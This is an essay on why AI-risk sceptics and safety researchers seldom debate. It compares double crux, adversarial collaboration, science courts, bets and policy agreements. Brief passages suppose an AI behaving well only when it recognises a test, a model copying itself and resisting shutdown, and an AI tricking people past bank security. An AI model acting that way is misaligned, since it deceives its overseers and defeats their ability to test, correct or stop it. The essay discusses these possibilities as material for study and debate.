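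Debating in public takes a researcher days of preparation and produces no publication or new result. A safety researcher may still agree to debate in order to warn people. A sceptic who thinks the danger is imaginary has less to gain, because even a clear win would only remove a worry that the sceptic thinks people should never have had.

There is some evidence that paying participants helps. The adversarial collaboration of 2023 paid by the hour, and the median sceptic spent 80 hours on it. By contrast, Severin Field emailed 1,090 people in AI a survey that took about 15 minutes, and roughly one in ten answered (*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, 2025). The low response shows how little unpaid time an organiser can expect from busy people, but it isn't strong evidence of reluctance to discuss risk, since other surveys of AI experts get similar response rates.

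Pinker wrote two letters, one of them as long as a short book chapter, and recorded a podcast. He was willing to spend many hours on the subject, so lack of time doesn't explain his refusal to debate.

#### Lending an opponent standing

Biologists have often refused to debate creationists because sharing a stage makes the two views look equally respectable. Some researchers may feel the same way about debating AI risk, but nobody prominent seems to have publicly given this reason for declining.

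One possible reason to decline is the argument that talking about AGI is itself harmful. Salvaggio thinks one of the biggest risks of AGI comes from believing in it, because people who expect superhuman machines soon will put too much trust in the fragile ones they already have. Someone who accepts this has a reason to avoid debating AI takeover, since even arguing against it helps to present it as a serious possibility. Salvaggio himself, however, wants more sceptics to join the discussion.

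Some of the people with the most reason to worry that debating will raise an opponent's standing have debated anyway. Emily Bender thinks companies exaggerate what their models can do, yet she debated Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI on stage. Pinker doesn't fit the explanation either. He called Alexander brilliant and answered him twice in a widely read magazine, which probably did more for Alexander's standing than one evening of debate would have.

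### Old insults

Pinker and people worried about existential risk were quarrelling long before the 2026 letters. In January 2019, Émile Torres, then still part of the longtermist community, attacked *Enlightenment Now* in Salon. Why Evolution Is True's *A response from Steve Pinker to Salon's hit piece on Enlightenment Now* (2019) quotes the end of the Salon article, where Torres told readers not to assume that Pinker's scholarship was reliable and to search his book for errors he might have hidden on purpose.

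Pinker could be harsh too. Marginal Revolution's *Steven Pinker on existential risk* (2023) quotes him as writing that people worried about AI shared "a bad epistemic habit" with parts of the rationalist and effective altruist movements, which was to start with a few assumptions and then add one dubious assumption after another. He mocked the movements for going from preventing malaria to filling the galaxy with supercomputers that host trillions of minds.

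Members of the group are likely to take this criticism personally, even if Pinker can say, as he did to Alexander, that it attacks a way of thinking and names nobody. That distinction is harder to maintain when the criticism is about people's habits rather than a particular claim.

Insults can make a conversation less likely, but they didn't prevent one between Pinker and Aaronson. Three years after the Salon article, Pinker offered to send an essay on AI to either Alexander or Aaronson, according to *Scott Aaronson and Steven Pinker debate AI scaling*, and a courteous exchange with Aaronson followed. In 2026 the insults prompted the challenge and also changed its purpose, because Alexander wanted Pinker to account for his past remarks as well as discuss the risk. An opponent can decline to account for past remarks without being afraid to discuss the risk.

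The effect on less famous researchers is harder to see, because someone who has watched colleagues mock others as "doomers" or "accelerationists" may ignore an invitation without explaining why.

### Money and motives

Researchers have little reason to debate people who they think don't mean what they say. A sceptic who thinks that warnings about AI are advertising, for example, will see a safety researcher's arguments as part of the sales pitch, and will want to expose who is paying for the arguments instead of answering them.

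In September 2026, after a widely shared resignation from the industry, a group of accounts on X began a campaign against former employees and other people who warn about AI. Johnston (2026), in *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?*, reports that the accounts called the warnings a bought-and-paid-for operation that served left-wing or globalist aims, or the interests of OpenAI and Anthropic. Johnston responds that industry insiders and political groups were promoting these attacks and had their own reasons for wanting AI left unregulated.

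Each side of the debate tells its followers to look at who funds the other. Johnston concedes that many well-funded groups are trying to spread their message about AI risk, and that any powerful interest deserves scepticism. Funding makes people less willing to treat an opponent's arguments as sincere, though it doesn't affect the size of the danger.

This obstacle, too, does not stop everyone. The sceptics in the 2023 study spent weeks in discussion with people they disagreed with, although Open Philanthropy, a funder closely associated with the worried side, paid for the project. Salvaggio, who is very critical of what he calls Big Tech's myths, met people in the AI risk community and became convinced that most were well-meaning experts and not frauds, though he still thought they were wrong. Meeting opponents may therefore do more to remove suspicion about their motives than to change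 anyone's mind about AI.

### Do opponents know each other's arguments?

People may also avoid the debate because they have never studied what the other side thinks, or assume it isn't worth studying. Field's survey is the most direct attempt to measure this among experts. All 111 respondents had taken graduate courses in machine learning or worked with it for at least a year. Most were academics whom Field found through papers at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. Respondents rated how well they knew four terms from AI safety and four from ordinary machine learning. The table shows how many had never heard of each term, or had heard of it but knew nothing more.

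| Term | Meaning | All respondents | Academics |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI alignment problem | How to make AI reliably pursue human values and interests | 33% | 30% |
| Scalable oversight | Ways to supervise AI that is more capable than people | 58% | 63% |
| Instrumental convergence | The tendency of very different goals to require the same means | 63% | 70% |
| Coherent extrapolated volition | What humanity would want if it were wiser and better informed | 77% | 80% |
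| Logistic regression | A basic method for predicting yes-or-no outcomes | 2% | 0% |
| Empirical risk minimisation | Choosing the model that makes the smallest errors on the training data | 43% | 26% |
| Markov random fields | A way to represent how many uncertain quantities depend on each other | 41% | 44% |

Only 21% knew instrumental convergence well or fairly well, although it is central to the case for concern and is the idea behind Stuart Russell's coffee robot. Safety researchers also had gaps in their knowledge. They knew the safety terms best but were somewhat less familiar with machine learning terms, especially difficult ones such as Markov random fields.

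People who knew the safety terms were more worried. Of those who knew scalable oversight well or fairly well, 15% agreed that "we can always just turn off our AIs if they behave badly", compared with 41% of the rest. Field concludes that some scepticism may come more from unfamiliarity with the research than from disagreement with it.

#### Does ignorance explain the doubts?

The figures support a weaker conclusion. The correlation between knowing about instrumental convergence and thinking that catastrophic risks are overstated was −0.23, so knowing about the concept accounts for only about 5% of the variation in that opinion. The causation could also run the other way, because people who already worry about AI are more likely to read about it.

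A few safety researchers could have produced much of the pattern by themselves. The published percentages for occupation fit a total of 86 answers, including eight from safety researchers, although that group's average ratings fit only seven. Most of these researchers came from the fellowship programme that funded the survey. They were less inclined than the other respondents to think the risks were overstated. If they also rated their knowledge of instrumental convergence two points higher on the five-point scale, these two differences alone would give a correlation of about −0.2, even if knowledge made no difference among the other respondents.

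Experts can also know an idea without knowing the term for it. Although 63% were unfamiliar with the term "instrumental convergence", 51% agreed that drives for self-preservation and control would emerge in sufficiently advanced AI, which is much of the idea. Many experts also didn't recognise the term "empirical risk minimisation", though they had presumably trained models to make fewer errors, which is what it describes.

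The groups also disagreed about technical matters that learning the terminology wouldn't settle. Respondents rated each statement from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree).

| Statement | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existing machine learning methods can produce AGI | 3.57 | 2.40 | 2.29 |
| People can always turn off AIs that behave badly | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
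| Catastrophic risks from AI are overstated | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
| Technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 4.71 | 3.95 | 3.71 |

An academic who doubts that current methods can lead to AGI may know all the safety arguments and still think they concern machines that nobody can build yet. One respondent said the biggest misconception about catastrophic risk is that people can turn off AIs that misbehave, while another said it is that AI will eventually behave in a way that destroys humans.

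Still, the gap is smaller than the public quarrel suggests. In the whole sample, 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, and 43% agreed that such risks are overstated, so at least 20% agreed with both. These people might be the most useful participants in a debate, but an organiser who wants two opposed teams would struggle to assign them to a side.

Field also tested whether a short text could change people's minds. Each respondent read one of four passages, by Russell, the computer scientist Bill Joy, the former OpenAI employee Leopold Aschenbrenner, or a Wired journalist whose article mentioned neither AGI nor extinction. Concern rose slightly afterwards, but the rise could have been due to chance, and the alarming passages had much the same effect as the Wired article. Only 87 people reached the last part of the survey, so the test could easily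 have missed a modest effect. But if ignorance were the main cause of scepticism, Russell's explanation should have made more difference.

#### What sceptics say in private

In interviews with 97 AI researchers, 30 said at some point that AGI would never happen, but 9 of those 30 also estimated when it might. Four of the nine said more than 200 years, three said 50 to 200, and two said less than 50. *Draft quantitative analysis of interviews with 97 AI researchers* notes that people who hadn't thought about the question before seemed more likely to revise their answers. Some may only have been humouring the interviewer, but someone who says "never" when they first hear the question doesn't yet have a settled position.

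Even effective altruists, whose movement has spent years discussing AI risk, may not know the arguments well. In *Why EAs are skeptical about AI Safety*, Trötzmüller (2022) recalls casual conversations with many who doubted that the risk was important. Some had well-reasoned arguments, while others relied on arguments that had already been convincingly refuted in texts they had never come across. These conversations led him to interview 22 effective altruists who doubted the risk or thought it got too much attention. Because he chose only sceptics, the interviews show what kinds of doubt exist but not how common they are.

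Several interviewees thought current AI lacked something essential, and that better language models were no evidence that anyone was close to finding it. Others said a machine would need money, chips and human help to take over, and that people would notice. One wanted "more concrete data" on AI systems that had already gone wrong, and another dismissed published probabilities as reflecting someone's beliefs rather than research.

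These doubts don't all come from ignorance. Pinker made the same objection to probabilities four years later, after reading a great deal of the other side's writing. The request for examples was reasonable in 2022, and the agent break-ins of 2026 have since partly met it. But one interviewee thought it extremely far-fetched that an AI could trick people into helping it get past a bank's security, an idea that is much less far-fetched now.

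Trötzmüller had studied AI safety for about 150 hours and believed the risk was substantial. Talking to 22 people who disagreed helped him understand their objections better, but it didn't change his position much. By the end of the larger 2023 forecasting study, the sceptics could accurately summarise the worried side's case, and they still rejected it. Ignorance of the other side's case can keep people from starting a useful argument, but they may still disagree after learning it.

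Safety researchers are partly responsible for how little others know. In *Big Picture AI Safety*, people working in the field named mistakes they thought their own movement had made. There was no consensus, but common complaints included too much reliance on theory, too little contact with outsiders, and extreme views that put people off. An engineer who first encounters the subject through abstract theory or extreme views may decide there is nothing to debate.

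None of these studies asked whether people would debate an opponent in public, so they can't show that ignorance leads anyone to refuse. They do show that many sceptics are willing to talk. Trötzmüller found 22 by posting on Reddit, Slack and Facebook, and 11 agreed to argue for weeks in the 2023 study. Both groups could explain themselves at length, with no audience to vote on the result.

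## Which forms of exchange might work better?

Scott Alexander and Steven Pinker both thought live debate was a poor way to find the truth. People have proposed several other forms of exchange, some long before many researchers worried about AI. Most of these don't need an audience, but they still need opponents who are willing to take part.

### Double crux

In a double crux, two people look for one question that is a crux for both of them. The method comes from the Center for Applied Rationality, or CFAR, which teaches reasoning at workshops and thinks the method could help with subjects as hard as existential risk. It has five steps:

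1. The two people find a claim on which they disagree, or to which they give clearly different probabilities.
2. They define its terms and replace general statements with numbers or specific cases.
3. Each works out alone what would change their own mind, and then they compare lists.
4. When a question appears on both lists, each imagines learning the answer and checks whether their view would really change.
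5. If they can't answer the question yet, they look for a narrower one underneath it.

Suppose Maya, a safety researcher, puts the chance of an AI-caused catastrophe this century at 30%, and Daniel, a sceptic, puts it at 2%. They agree that "catastrophe" means that people permanently lose control of their future. Maya starts with the speed of progress, saying that AI could be doing its own research within five years, and asks Daniel whether that would worry him. He says it wouldn't, because developers would test each new system and fix any faults. Maya drops the subject, since Daniel could accept everything she believes about speed and still put the chance at 2%.

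"What if the tests don't work?" she asks. "A model might behave well only because it recognises a test." "If developers still can't catch that in 2030, I'd go up to 15%," Daniel says. "But I expect they'll catch it." Maya says that if they can, she'll go down to 5%. She puts the chance that developers will fail at 70%, and he puts it at 10%. These answers determine what each of them should believe in either case.

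| | Maya | Daniel | Ratio of their odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Now | 30% | 2% | 21 |
| Developers can't catch it | 41% | 15% | 4 |
| Developers can catch it | 5% | 0.6% | 9 |

Either answer would bring their estimates of the odds of catastrophe much closer together, because a large part of the gap comes from their disagreement about the tests. They could now design a trial in which an outside team trains some models to misbehave only when nobody is testing them, and developers try to pick those models out.

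Real opponents seldom find such a good question. CFAR's strict definition is even more demanding than this example, since it requires an answer that would make one of the two people give up their position entirely. In the 2023 forecasting study, learning the answer to the best single question would have removed only about 5% of a typical pair's disagreement. CFAR also mentions people who have eight reasons for a belief, any five of which would be enough, so they could lose three without changing their minds.

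People often spend hours arguing over points that neither side's view depends on, and double crux helps them avoid this. It works badly between people who distrust each other. CFAR warns that an angry opponent will see a request for the reasons behind their beliefs as a trap. It also admits that finding the cruxes is the part of the method it knows least about teaching.

The evidence that double crux works is mostly anecdotal. One local group reported moderate success, while another found that its members couldn't practise on disagreements they had invented. An early critic suspected that the search for a crux matters less than having something to do besides trying to win. A trial comparing double crux with ordinary friendly conversation could test this, but nobody seems to have run one.

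### Adversarial collaboration

If Maya and Daniel ran their trial together and agreed beforehand on how to read the results, they would be starting an adversarial collaboration. Effective altruists have circulated a proposal for a leading safety researcher and a respected sceptic to do something like this in public. They would choose a question, argue about it, devise tests where they could, and write a joint account of what they now believed. The account would show outsiders where the disagreement lay, and the sceptic's signature on it would make the subject more respectable.

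The proposer worried that the two authors might write to win, or might have only thought experiments to argue from. A critic thought it would be harder to get sceptics to engage seriously in the first place, because most hadn't looked closely at the arguments and wouldn't care enough to do so. Others pointed out that no single sceptic could speak for the rest. Volunteers may also drop out, as many teams did when Alexander ran a contest on his blog in 2019 for adversarial collaborations on any subject.

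The critic was partly wrong, since eleven sceptics joined the paid 2023 study, and Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor wrote an essay with their opponents. But most of the eleven were generalists, and Narayanan and Kapoor already studied AI's effects professionally. No AI researcher as prominent and as dismissive of the danger as Yann LeCun appears to have joined such a project.

#### The record in other sciences

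The psychologist Daniel Kahneman coined the term "adversarial collaboration". According to Replication Index's *Scoring Adverserial Collaborations* (2026), it was meant to resolve academic disputes that can otherwise last for decades because researchers mostly run studies that support their own views. Even scientists who know about this bias often fail to overcome it, but an opponent who helps design the study has a strong incentive to notice it.

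Kahneman's own collaborations had mixed results. In one, he and the psychologist Ralph Hertwig ran experiments, with Barbara Mellers as neutral arbiter, to test whether people still make a well-known mistake about probability when a question mentions numbers of people instead of chances. The two men still disagreed about what the results meant.

A later collaboration went better. Kahneman had found that people's day-to-day happiness stops rising above a certain income, while Matthew Killingsworth had found that it keeps rising. With Mellers again as arbiter, they reanalysed the data and found that happiness levels off only among the least happy people, so each researcher had been right about part of the population.

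Kahneman nevertheless came to think that opponents seldom change their minds, and *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* likewise reports that few adversaries did. The happiness dispute was an unusually easy case, because both men trusted the same kind of data and much of it already existed.

The most ambitious recent attempt compared two theories of consciousness. Integrated information theory holds that consciousness depends on how tightly a system's parts work as a whole, and places it mainly at the back of the brain. Global neuronal workspace theory holds that a person becomes conscious of something when the brain broadcasts information about it widely, partly through regions at the front. Supporters of both theories agreed in advance on what each predicted, and other laboratories recorded the brain activity of 256 people while they looked at images. Nature published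 the results in April 2025.

Both theories did badly on important predictions. Supporters of the first expected areas at the back of the brain to stay synchronised for as long as a person saw an image, but the researchers didn't find this. Supporters of the second expected a burst of activity at the front when the image disappeared, but it was mostly missing. The leading theorists on both sides argued that the failures mattered less than they seemed to, and kept their theories.

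The study also failed to reduce hostility in the field. After the first results came out in 2023, more than a hundred researchers signed an open letter that called integrated information theory pseudoscience. They objected partly to news coverage that treated it as a leading theory. Critics repeated the charge in a journal in 2025. Most of this hostility came from people outside the collaboration, who had never agreed to its terms.

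The same could easily happen with AI. If LeCun and Yoshua Bengio agreed on a test, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Timnit Gebru could still call it the wrong test. The theorists' reaction also shows why opponents should write down beforehand both what they predict and how much each result would change their minds, as the forecasters in the 2023 study did. A sceptic who has said that a certain finding would raise their estimate to 1% can't easily call it irrelevant later.

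#### Help from AI

Some of the work that makes volunteers drop out is clerical, such as sorting each side's claims and drafting possible experiments. *AI assists adversarial collaboration in debate on minority salience* (Mellers, Yuan and colleagues, June 2026) describes a project that gave this work to language models. Two groups of psychologists disagreed about why people overestimate the share of minority faces in a display. One question was whether the error is larger when the minority in the display is also a minority where the viewer lives.

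The models extracted the competing claims, which helped to identify the central disagreements, and then suggested experiments. The psychologists refined the suggestions into two studies and registered the plans in advance. They varied the ethnicity of the minority faces and the ethnic make-up of the participants' communities. Participants overestimated the minority's share, and by more when the group was also a minority in their own community. After both camps saw the data, their confidence in the main hypotheses converged.

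This is a better outcome than most adversarial collaborations reach, but Mellers and colleagues didn't compare their method with collaboration without AI, so the model's contribution is unclear. The dispute was also one that two experiments could largely settle. The models are meant to serve as an impartial observer, but opponents in the AI risk debate may not accept a product of OpenAI or Anthropic in that role. Language models also produce their own estimates of the existential risk from AI, which Kauk found to be about 10%.

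AI could also take the place of a human opponent. People often avoid talking to those who disagree with them because it is unpleasant or inconvenient. The preprint *Conversing with a disagreeing LLM improves people’s inaccurate predictions* reports that arguing with a language model made people's mistaken forecasts more accurate. A sceptic could hear the case for concern this way in private, without needing an invitation or risking insults. But only the sceptic would learn anything, and nobody would be accountable for what the model says.

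### The science court

Arthur Kantrowitz, an American physicist and engineer, thought public arguments about technology mixed scientific questions with political and moral ones. In 1967 he proposed an "Institution for Scientific Judgment", which journalists later nicknamed the science court. In *Science Court*, Jurs (2010) traces the idea's development up to 1976, when a White House task force chaired by Kantrowitz published a detailed plan.

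Under that plan, groups with an interest in a dispute would apply to argue each side. The chosen advocates would first list the facts that both accepted. They would then argue about the remaining factual questions before a panel of scientists acting as judges, and could cross-examine each other. Kantrowitz wanted judges from neighbouring fields, who could follow the evidence but were less likely to have made up their minds. The judges would publish the agreed facts, their findings on the disputed ones, and a list of questions nobody could yet answer, but they would not recommend a policy.

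An AI case might concern whether a certain model can copy itself and resist shutdown. Politicians would decide whether to ban the model. Separating these questions would have helped in Toronto, where the debaters kept moving from the size of the danger to what to do about it.

#### Why nobody set one up

About 250 people discussed the plan at Leesburg, Virginia, in September 1976. The anthropologist Margaret Mead, its most famous critic, ended up supporting a trial run, and by the following January the leaders of 28 scientific organisations had endorsed one. Within days Jimmy Carter replaced Gerald Ford as president. Allan Mazur, who had independently come up with much the same idea and sat on the task force, recalls in *The Science Court* (1993) that the new administration wasn't hostile to the court but had other priorities. Some people later suggested using the court for a dispute about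 a power line in Minnesota, but that didn't happen either.

The plan also had critics. Barry Casper argued that choosing which facts to judge is already a political decision. Some thought any scientist who understood a dispute well enough to judge it would already have an opinion, and others thought the public would treat the court's findings as official truth. Jurs quotes one critic who called the plan "profoundly naïve, internally inconsistent, and inherently unworkable".

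Small trials at universities answered some of these objections. Mazur refereed one on whether the electromagnetic fields around high-voltage power lines harm people's health. The main scientists on the two sides had appeared at the same hearings over three years but had never discussed their disagreement directly. Mazur asked those who feared harm to list their factual claims. Their opponents called the claims vague and untestable, the first side rewrote them, and the opponents generally found the new list much better.

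Mazur also refereed or followed trials on toxic waste and missile defence. In his experience, opponents misunderstood each other's positions and disagreed about fewer facts than anyone had thought. They could separate facts from policy without much trouble. No judge could have answered the few questions that remained, because the data didn't exist. He concluded that the court didn't need judges. A referee could help the two sides write one list of facts they accept and another of facts they dispute, for policy makers to use.

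Mazur was assessing his own invention and the trials were small, but his account fits the AI exchanges well. Kapoor and the *AI 2027* team also found, once they met, that they agreed on a lot, and they still disagree mostly about questions on which nobody has data.

He also observed, less encouragingly, that in every trial the side losing the policy fight wanted to take part, while the winning side needed prodding, presumably because it could only lose ground. In Washington, the people who want to slow AI development have been losing, so they have more reason to ask for a hearing than those who want to speed it up. A legislature, unlike a debating society, could require AI companies to attend.

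### Bets

Two people can bet without agreeing about anything except how to settle the bet. They find an event they give different probabilities, write down terms they both accept, and wait for the outcome. Neither has to persuade the other or perform for an audience, so bets may suit people who, like Pinker, refuse to debate.

#### The olympiad

Paul Christiano and Yudkowsky made the best-known bet in the AI dispute. Christiano set out its terms in *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*, a few months after their conversations of 2021. They were predicting whether, by 2025, an AI would be able to win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad under contest conditions. Christiano gave this 8%, and Yudkowsky at least 16%. They staked credibility instead of money, which they measured in bits:

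credit = log₂(winner's probability of the actual result / loser's probability of it)

If an AI won gold, Yudkowsky would earn log₂(16/8) = 1 bit. If none did, Christiano would earn log₂(92/84), or about an eighth of a bit, because both men had expected that result. By this rule, an observer who trusted the two men equally should trust Yudkowsky twice as much as Christiano after a gold medal. Christiano first recommended this update, then withdrew the advice because neither man had thought about the question for long.

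In July 2025, a Google DeepMind model reached gold-medal standard, solving five of the six olympiad problems within the contest's time limit and scoring 35 points out of 42, according to *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard* (Luong and Lockhart, 2025). The olympiad's own coordinators graded its answers, and Christiano conceded.

He had also said in advance that if he lost, he would raise his credence in AI that transforms the world by 2040 from 25% to perhaps 40%, and in a sudden takeoff from 30% to 50%. He would move somewhat less if the winning AI couldn't solve the hardest problems. This smaller update applies, because the Gemini model failed on the sixth problem, which counted as the hardest under his rules. Few other participants in the AI dispute have said so precisely how one result would change their view of the larger question.

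The bet still tested very little of what divided the two men. Christiano wrote that it provided little evidence about the nature of intelligence or about whether progress in busy fields is gradual. They had looked for better questions, and Yudkowsky suggested several events that seemed more likely on Christiano's theory than on his own, such as a company spending $10 trillion to train one model. Christiano replied that he didn't expect such spending until after people had faced the danger from AI. They also considered betting on rapid economic growth, but Yudkowsky could hardly have won that bet until just before the end of the world.

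Yudkowsky also thought the gold medal was unlikely, though less so than Christiano did. He gave it a 16% chance, so his victory doesn't show that he foresaw it.

#### The end of the world

A person who bets on human extinction and wins can't collect the money. The economist Bryan Caplan, who finds the fear of AI fanciful, solved this problem by paying Eliezer Yudkowsky $100 up front, as he explains in *My End-of-the-World Bet with Eliezer Yudkowsky* (Caplan, 2017). Yudkowsky will owe him $200, adjusted for inflation, if AI hasn't ended the world by 1 January 2030. Caplan wins if any biological humans are still "running around on the surface of the Earth".

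The bet shows less about Yudkowsky's beliefs than it appears to, because it is also a loan. He gains from it if the $100 is worth more to him than the repayment he expects to make:

100 > (1 − p) × 200 / (1 + r)¹³

Here *p* is his credence that AI will end the world by 2030, and *r* is the interest rate after inflation. At a rate of 2%, he should accept only if *p* is above about 35%. At 5.5%, he could accept even if *p* were zero, since money would double in 13 years anyway. Caplan describes the bet as mainly a bet that interest rates will stay below 5.5%.

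Nobody else took up the offer for nine years. Then *Another End-of-the-World Bet* (Caplan, 2026) announced that Greg Colbourn had accepted $250 and would repay $500 on the same date as in the first bet. His acceptance is stronger evidence of what he believes, because he has to repay double in less than four years. At an interest rate of 2%, the deal makes sense only for someone who thinks the chance that the world will end by then is above about 46%.

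Caplan says he has never met a pessimist who was borrowing heavily to enjoy the last years, as they would if they took their own view seriously. This is unfair to most of them. The worried participants in the 2023 study gave a median probability of 20% to a catastrophe by 2100, and presumably would have given a much lower one for 2030. With probabilities that low, they would expect to lose money on his terms, so refusing doesn't make them insincere.

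Bets on earlier signs of change avoid the problem of collecting. In Caplan's *My Feast-or-Famine AI Bet with Holden Karnofsky*, Karnofsky wins $5,000 if AI changes the world economy dramatically, for better or worse, by the end of 2044. A fourfold jump in world output is one way to win. Caplan decides whether the conditions are met, which requires a good deal of trust between them. They may also have to wait eighteen more years for the result.

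Bets discourage vague claims and leave a public record. But they don't require either person to understand why the other disagrees, and someone can win for reasons unrelated to their theory.

### Agreeing on policy without agreeing on reasons

Some opponents may do better to set aside their dispute about risk and look for an incompletely theorized agreement, as Charlotte Stix and Matthijs Maas recommended in 2021. Judges reach such agreements when they decide a case the same way but disagree about the principle behind the decision.

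Opponents in the AI dispute would start with a specific policy instead of a theory. Each side would check the policy against its own aims, and the two would then agree on wording that leaves out their reasons. For example, a rule requiring companies to report serious accidents would help ethicists learn whom AI has harmed and help safety researchers learn whether people are losing control of it. The equivalent in research is the "bridging problems" that both groups study.

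This removes the two largest obstacles, different priors and different values. It also led unions and campaigners against extinction to endorse the same declaration in 2026. But an agreement without shared reasons is likely to hold only while each side's reasons support the same actions. If the agency that collects accident reports can investigate only ten of them, the ethicist and the safety researcher may choose different ones, and the wording they signed gives no basis for deciding between them.

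#### Conferences that mix the camps

People have to meet before they can find such policies. The Curve, a conference first held in Berkeley, California, in November 2024, invites people with conflicting views on AI. Opponents can talk there over a meal without having to prepare a speech or win a debate. The clearest result of any such meeting so far is the essay that the *AI 2027* and *AI as Normal Technology* teams wrote together, though conversations at The Curve were only one of its sources.

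Fathom's *The Ashby Workshops* (2025) reports on a similar meeting of 180 people from government, business, universities and civil society, held in Virginia in January 2025. The guests agreed most strongly that the United States must lead the world in AI and that the public needs to learn more about it. They also broadly supported third-party testing and more investment in safety, and many favoured guardrails against the most extreme risks.

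Such agreement is easier to reach when the wording is loose. "Leading in AI" could mean building the most powerful models first or governing them best, and the guests wanted both. They disagreed on more specific questions, such as whether to start by recruiting skilled workers from abroad or by training Americans. Fathom organised the meeting and decided what counted as consensus. Someone who wanted all countries to stop building advanced AI might have objected to the main conclusion.

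Mixed conferences also depend on who accepts the invitation. People who think talk of superintelligence is nonsense are the least likely to spend a weekend discussing it, and those who do may feel as out of place as Eryk Salvaggio did. Organisers can reduce this problem by inviting enough doubters that none feels alone.

### How the forms compare

The last three columns of the table rate each form on the three kinds of resolution. The ratings for the science court depend on small trials about other subjects, and the ratings for AI-assisted collaboration depend on a single psychology project.

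| Form | Cost | Would opponents join? | Closer estimates | Clearer cruxes | Agreement on policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Double crux | A few hours | Yes, if they trust each other | Seldom | Yes | Sometimes, as a by-product |
| Adversarial collaboration | Weeks to years, and often pay | Some, especially if someone pays them | Slightly, so far | Yes | Possible |
| The same with AI assistance | Probably less work | Unknown for AI risk | Yes in psychology, untried on AI risk | Probably | Untried |
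| Science court with a referee | Weeks or months | Mainly the side that is losing the policy fight | Unlikely | Yes, about facts | No, the rules exclude policy |
| Bets | Little work, but years of waiting | A few | Slowly, once results arrive | Sometimes, while choosing the question | No |
| Policy agreement without shared reasons | Weeks of drafting | Many | No | No | Yes |
| Mixed conferences | A few days, and an organiser with money | Many, but few who dismiss the subject | Little evidence | Sometimes | Sometimes, often in loose terms |
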